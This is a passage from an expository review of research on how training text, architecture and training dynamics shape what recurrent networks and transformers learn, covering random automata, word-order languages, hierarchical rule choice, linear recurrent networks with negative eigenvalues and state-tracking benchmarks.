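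In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) varied the text by generating it from 2,100 random probabilistic automata, each with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols. They trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and as many transformers on samples of 20,000 strings. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model and its automaton, which is zero when the model gives every string its correct probability.

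Borenstein and colleagues were especially interested in a property of automata called rank, and they prove that a network needs at least as many hidden units as an automaton's rank to match it exactly. An automaton has one list of next-symbol scores for each state, and its rank is the number of basic lists needed to build them all as weighted sums. In an automaton with 16 states and a rank of 2, every state's list is a weighted sum of the same two lists. A network computes its scores by multiplying its hidden state by a matrix, so a network with D hidden units can only produce weighted sums of D basic lists.

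The table shows how much the divergence changed, in bits, when a property rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same. The average divergence was about 8.7 bits for recurrent networks and 13.5 for transformers.

| Property | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | +4.10 | +2.99 |
| Average string length | +3.21 | +11.70 |
| Number of states | +0.68 | +0.60 |
| Randomness (entropy) of the source | −0.88 | −7.89 |
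| Size of the network's hidden state | −0.63 | −2.76 |

The number of states mattered much less than the number of independent patterns of prediction, although no automaton had more than 16 states. This fits the prediction view, since the loss depends on states only through the predictions they produce. Length had an effect partly because the divergence sums errors over the whole string.

The short-range view predicts that a text will be hard to learn if nearby symbols reveal little about the next one. Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*. Their measure, m-local entropy, is the average uncertainty about a symbol given the m − 1 symbols before it. It equals the lowest loss that an n-gram model could reach using the same m − 1 symbols.

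In one experiment, researchers reordered the words in about 200,000 sentences of English news text by fixed rules. One rule puts the words in even positions first, so that "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "cat on mat the sat the". Anyone who knows the rule can undo it, so no information is lost, and a perfect predictor would have the same average loss on every version. But reordering can make the next word harder to predict from only the few words before it. Local entropy, which measures this uncertainty, was 2.92 for the original text when calculated with three preceding words, 2.98 for reversed sentences and 4.60 when a rule shuffled the words across each whole sentence.

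Across 124 versions of the text, this measure accounted for 92% of the variation in the LSTM's loss and almost as much of the transformer's. The similar results suggest that local predictability matters for both architectures. But shuffling also breaks up phrases and moves verbs away from their subjects, and Someya and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational. They found the same tendency on 225 random automata, where the LSTMs came closer to the source than the transformers did. The results show that networks learn locally predictable text more easily, but they don't show that trained networks use only local information.

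### Controlling what the training strings contain

Random automata differ in many ways at once. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a source sometimes emits a string of a's and otherwise a string with an odd number of b's. Making the second kind rarer gives a network less practice at parity but also changes the average length of the training strings. If the network then does badly on parity, either change could be responsible.

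The researchers therefore built a sampler that fixes how often a chosen symbol or state occurs while leaving the automaton unchanged. For every state, it calculates the probability that the rest of the string will contain zero, one, two or more occurrences. It then adjusts each step to reach the required number.

For example, take a source with one state that stops with probability 1/2, emits a with probability 1/4 and emits b with probability 1/4. Two thirds of its strings contain no b, and two ninths contain exactly one. To produce a string with exactly one b, the sampler starts by choosing b with probability

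(1/4 × 2/3) / (2/9) = 3/4

and a with probability 1/4. It can't stop yet. After the b, it stops with probability 3/4 and emits an a with probability 1/4. The results have the same distribution as the source's own strings that contain one b.

On random automata with 50 states, two ways of measuring how a symbol's frequency affects errors gave opposite trends at low counts. When the researchers used the usual method, comparing corpora (sets of training strings) in which the symbol happened to be rare or common, errors on that symbol rose with its frequency up to about 250 occurrences and then fell. When they controlled the count themselves, errors fell as it increased. The usual method showed an initial rise because the automata that rarely produced the symbol were easier to learn.

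Snæbjarnarson and colleagues list the studies by Borenstein and Someya among those that don't control for such effects. The result for rank is better controlled than the others, because Borenstein and colleagues built groups of up to eight automata with the same states and transitions and varied only the rank within each group. But this also changed the symbol probabilities, and with them the entropy and the average string length.

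The controlled experiment also compared architectures on the same text. As the number of parity examples grew, the transformer's error in the "odd" state levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of that level. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues tested only one size of each architecture and present the comparison as an illustration of their method, but it agrees with the earlier results on parity.

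### Music, code and brackets before Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, kept the architecture fixed and changed the text completely. They trained three-layer LSTMs on various kinds of sequence, froze the recurrent weights, and then used Spanish text to adjust only the vectors that represent individual words. The LSTM's ability to relate words to one another therefore had to come from the first stage.

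The table gives the perplexity on new Spanish text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, where the loss is computed with natural logarithms. A perplexity of 100 means that the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

| First training text | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally likely | 514 |
| Random words with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
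| Piano music | 256 |
| Matched pairs, nested | 171 |
| Matched pairs, free to cross | 170 |
| Java code without comments | 139 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

The texts of matched pairs used numbers as brackets, and a number closed its pair when it appeared a second time. In the nested text, every step either opened a new pair, with probability 0.4, or closed the most recent one. In the other text, the gap between a number's two appearances was drawn from the distances between grammatically linked words in Spanish, regardless of what came in between. The only difference between this text and random words was that every number appeared twice, yet it reduced perplexity by about 323.

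An LSTM can therefore learn something useful for Spanish from structured sequences that share no vocabulary with it. Nesting gave no extra benefit, so the useful skill may have been matching a token to an earlier one rather than maintaining a stack.

The experiment is better evidence that the training text shapes the recurrent weights than of which structure those weights contain. In the nested text, 60% of pairs closed immediately after opening, so a deep stack was rarely necessary. The crossing text had an advantage because the distances between its paired tokens came from Spanish. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky point out that the LSTM trained on nested pairs may still have represented the hierarchy.

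### Word order

To compare architectures fairly, researchers need texts that differ in only one respect. For *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, White and Cotterell (2021) wrote a small grammar with invented words, relative clauses and subject-verb agreement, and gave it six switches that control word order. One switch sets whether the verb comes before or after its object, and another sets whether adjectives come before or after nouns. The 64 combinations give 64 languages containing the same sentences with their words in different orders.

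LSTMs predicted all 64 languages about equally well, while transformers did noticeably better on some than on others. Neither architecture favoured the orders common in human languages, and both did best with the object first and the subject last, an order found in very few languages. Since the sentences were otherwise identical, the difference between LSTMs and transformers must come from the architecture or from how it interacts with training.

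Later studies complicate the result. *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?* (2025) used 96 artificial languages and a different type of grammar, and found that recurrent networks, especially simple ones, tended to do better on word orders that are more common in human languages. Transformers matched human languages least well on longer sentences. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (2026) identifies a confound in White and Cotterell's design, where a single switch controlled the position of both objects and subordinate clauses. It varies the two separately across 192 languages, and its subtitle attributes word-order preferences to the data.

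According to all these studies, recurrent networks can learn many word orders, so recurrence by itself does not limit a network to the word order of any one language.

### Choosing between two rules

A stricter test of architecture is to give several networks examples that fit two rules and see which rule they adopt. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) did this in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, extending the 2018 study by McCoy and others in which networks turned statements into questions. In every training example, the main clause's auxiliary verb was also the first auxiliary in the sentence. A network could therefore learn to move either the main clause's auxiliary or the first auxiliary.

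The two rules gave different questions for the test sentences. From "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the hierarchical rule produces a question starting with "Do", and the word-order rule one starting with "Don't". Each network had an encoder that read the statement and a decoder that produced the question. Some also had attention, which lets the decoder use all of the encoder's hidden states, selecting among them by position alone or by comparing their contents.

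The table gives the median percentage, over 100 runs, of test questions that started with the main auxiliary. The dash marks a network that failed to learn the basic task.

| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | – | 43 | 64 |
| GRU | 1 | 78 | 17 |
| LSTM | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Neither the type of unit nor the type of attention had a consistent effect by itself. Content-based attention made simple recurrent networks prefer the hierarchical rule, while in GRUs it had the opposite effect from position-based attention.

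LSTMs nearly always chose the word-order rule. McCoy and colleagues suspected this was because an LSTM can count, which helps it track a word's position. When they limited the values in the memory cells to a fixed range, the score of the LSTM with position-based attention rose from 5% to 43%. Removing the corresponding limit from the GRU lowered its score from 78% to 54%. The ability to count, which helps LSTMs match brackets, thus seems to have made the wrong grammatical rule easier to find.

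The only networks that consistently followed hierarchical rules, both here and on a second task involving verb tense, combined words according to a correct parse tree that the researchers supplied. An LSTM designed to build its own implicit tree scored only 5%. Marking each sentence's structure in the input did not make sequential networks follow hierarchical rules consistently either.

These results come from networks trained from scratch on a small, deliberately ambiguous set of sentences. *Coloring the Blank Slate* (2022) reports that encoder-decoder models gain a hierarchical bias from pre-training, in which they are first trained on a large body of general text. A tree-shaped architecture is therefore not the only possible source of that bias.

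### Linear recurrent networks

Recent recurrent models allow a cleaner test of architecture, because researchers can change a single mathematical property of the update. In a linear recurrent network, the hidden state follows

h_t = A(x_t) h_(t−1) + B(x_t)

The matrix A and the vector or matrix B depend on the current symbol, but no nonlinear function such as tanh acts on the hidden state between steps. A computer can therefore combine the updates for different parts of a string in parallel, which makes training much faster. Mamba and DeltaNet are well-known examples of linear recurrent models, and many current models combine linear recurrent layers with attention.

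The simplest linear networks multiply each number in the hidden state by a factor between 0 and 1. Parity shows what this leaves out. Start with h = 1, and let the network multiply h by −1 when it reads a 1 and by 1 when it reads a 0. The string 10110 gives

| Symbol read | (start) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Hidden state | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

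The final value is negative, so the number of 1s is odd. With a positive multiplier, h can't alternate like this. If reading a 1 changes h to ah + b, with a between 0 and 1, a long run of 1s moves h steadily towards a limit, so longer odd and even runs are harder to tell apart. If a is exactly 1, h becomes a running count, and another part of the network has to work out whether the count is odd.

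In 2024, William Merrill and others showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the common linear designs cannot track arbitrary reorderings of five objects with a fixed number of layers. The same year, Yash Sarrof and others showed that the simplest networks with non-negative multipliers can handle only finite-state processes in which repeating the same input eventually stops changing the state. These networks therefore cannot handle parity, because each further 1 switches the state.

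In 2025, Riccardo Grazzi and others proposed allowing negative eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a vector that it does not turn, and a negative one reverses the vector's direction. DeltaNet uses the matrix

A = I − β k kᵀ

where I leaves the state unchanged, k is a vector of length 1, and β normally lies between 0 and 1. One eigenvalue is 1 − β, so raising the limit on β to 2 allows an eigenvalue of −1. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, the matrix swaps the two numbers in the hidden state. The same change therefore lets the network follow swaps between variables.

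The original argument assumed exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a network with only non-negative eigenvalues that recognises strings with an even number of a's by exploiting how a computer rounds numbers. What the network can compute therefore depends on the arithmetic, as with Siegelmann and Sontag's Turing machine.

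Negative eigenvalues are not enough for harder problems. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) compared two designs on reorderings of up to five objects. In one, each unit combines several of its own past values. This design could have negative eigenvalues but got worse as the number of objects grew. In the other, small groups of units exchange values at every step. It matched an LSTM on all the tasks when trained on enough data, with as few as 200,000 weights for five objects. An LSTM also exchanges values between units at every step, but across all of them, through the matrix applied to the previous hidden state.

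Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, using artificial grammars with distracting symbols. Their models could pick out relevant symbols without mixing information between parts of the state, but mixing was critical for generalising to sequences longer than those in training.

### Tracking variables in code

Most of these tasks supply the correct state after every symbol, but ordinary text does not. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues made the test closer to language modelling in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026). They trained networks only to predict the next token in records of interactive Python sessions, in which commands rearranged five variables and occasional print statements revealed part of the result.

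A DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned to track the variables and kept tracking them in longer sessions. The same network without negative eigenvalues failed, as did a transformer with the same number of weights (280 million). All three networks were trained on the same text, so the difference between the two DeltaNets comes from the permitted range of β.

In one layer of the successful network, a single head (an attention-like component) kept β close to 2. Restricting β in that head sharply reduced accuracy, while restricting it in any other head of the layer made no difference. Next-token prediction had produced a head specialised for tracking state, much as it produced number units in the English LSTM.

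The text of real programs often doesn't show which branch the program took, so a predictor has to maintain a belief state, meaning a probability for each state the program could be in. A linear update can remove states that are no longer possible, but it can't rescale the remaining probabilities, because that requires dividing by a total that changes each time. If every observation removed half the remaining probability, the unscaled numbers would be too small for 32-bit arithmetic after about 150 observations. Siems and colleagues show that linear networks can be worse than nonlinear ones in this setting. Classic recurrent networks, which are nonlinear, may therefore have an advantage on text that leaves the state uncertain, and this advantage wouldn't appear in tests where every update is visible.

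The 2026 benchmark StateBench ranks variable updates by difficulty. It tests several models of 275 million weights, trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, on sequences of up to 64,000. The table compares transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network.

| Update | Example | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | let x = 4 | Failed on much longer sequences | Perfect |
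| New value | x = 2 | Failed on much longer sequences | Perfect |
| Change to own value | x = x + 5 | Failed on much longer sequences | Perfect |
| Swap | x, y = y, x | Did not fully learn the training lengths | Perfect at training lengths only |

Gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked swaps up to roughly ten times the training length, but without them it began to fail as soon as sequences exceeded the training length. Transformers with one type of position code also worked up to about ten times the training length on the easier updates.

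The advantage on swaps disappeared in models trained on ordinary text. StateBench includes two openly available models with 7 billion weights, one a transformer and the other a mixture of attention and recurrent layers with negative eigenvalues. Both performed at chance on swaps at every length. Small mixed models trained directly on the task had learned it, so the architecture can track swaps, but ordinary training had not taught the larger mixed model to do so on this test. Four commercial models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, did well on the first two kinds of update but fell to chance on the last two somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

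### What transformers show about recurrence

Transformers now write long working programs without the hidden state that an LSTM passes from one symbol to the next. Recurrence is therefore not necessary for formal-looking output. These transformers are far larger than the LSTMs of 2015 and were trained on far more code. Those differences don't change the conclusion, but the transformers' success doesn't show how much recurrence helped the earlier networks.

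Bingbin Liu and others showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023) that transformers can also imitate an automaton without moving through its states one at a time. A transformer can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols on the state into a single function. For a string of eight symbols, the first layer combines them into four pairs, the second into two groups of four, and the third into a single function that gives the final state. Ten layers are enough for about 1,000 symbols.

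Some automata allow an even shorter method. For parity, a transformer can use attention to average the symbols across the whole string, recover the number of 1s from that average and check whether it is odd. The StateBench paper proves that an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle every finite-state process built from resets and counting in a cycle. It credits Liu and others with a similar earlier result. Tracking arbitrary swaps of five or more objects is not in this class.

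A shortcut of this kind gives the same answers as the automaton on strings short enough for the model's layers and numerical precision, but it may fail on longer ones. This is consistent with the weak length generalisation of transformers in the experiments by Delétang and colleagues and on StateBench. Models with similar output may therefore use different mechanisms.

A transformer can also use the text as memory, by reading the indentation of code or by writing down intermediate results and reading them later. When Siems and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained transformer on their Python sessions, its accuracy fell as the print statements that revealed the variables became less frequent. An LSTM reading the same session could keep the missing information in its hidden state, if it had learned to do so during training.

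### Starting weights, objectives and data order

Training can produce different rules even when the text and architecture are fixed. In the experiment on questions, McCoy and colleagues trained the same simple network with content-based attention many times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. The share of questions that followed the hierarchical rule ranged from 17% to 90% across runs. The scale of the starting weights determined whether van Rossem and Saxe's parity network became a lookup table or an automaton.

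The amount of training data has a similar effect. Dubinin and colleagues found that an LSTM tracked reorderings of three objects perfectly after training on 10,000 examples, but reached only 32% accuracy with 250. A network that fails after training on a small dataset may therefore just need more examples.

Some changes make a network easier to train without extending what it can represent. Dubinin and colleagues scaled the weights on the old state and the new input so that their absolute values together added up to 1. With this scaling, their linear networks improved considerably as they mixed more units or more past values. Without it, networks with the same update structure improved much more slowly.

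The training objective matters most when several solutions fit the training data almost equally well. Minimum description length favours exact counters over approximate ones, while the ordinary loss barely distinguishes between them. Butoi and colleagues got mixed results from adding next-symbol prediction, so it doesn't always improve the rule a network learns.

There is less evidence that data order matters. StateBench sorted its training sequences by how many of the updates could affect the final answer, from fewest to most. This made almost no difference to the recurrent and mixed models, and gave only one type of transformer a slight improvement. McCoy and colleagues varied the order of the examples and the starting weights together, so their wide range of results can't be attributed to either alone.

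### Which factor explains which part

The text best explains why the output resembles a formal language. LSTMs, transformers and n-gram models all reproduce the frequent patterns of code and markup, and local predictability affects LSTMs and transformers almost equally. Changing the architecture can improve the output considerably, but none of these architectures needs a built-in grammar to produce formal-looking output.

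The evidence suggests that tracking information over long distances depends on both the text and the architecture. The information has to be useful often enough in the text, and the network's update has to preserve it. The two DeltaNets show that a small change to the update can determine whether a network tracks variables at all. But a suitable update is not enough, since the mixed model had one and still failed on swaps.

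Of the three, training is the best-supported explanation for why a recurrent network would contain a small automaton. Neither the text nor the architecture forces equivalent prefixes to share a state, but in the parity experiments the scale of the starting weights determined whether they did. The evidence is much less complete for networks trained on natural text, where nobody has varied that scale and then checked whether equivalent prefixes come to share a state.

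No single factor explains why networks learn hierarchical rules. Among networks trained from scratch on ambiguous examples, only those given a correct parse tree learned such rules reliably, but pre-training on more text can also produce a preference for them. An LSTM can count without preferring grammatical structure, and when LSTMs were trained to form questions, counting seems to have worked against that preference.
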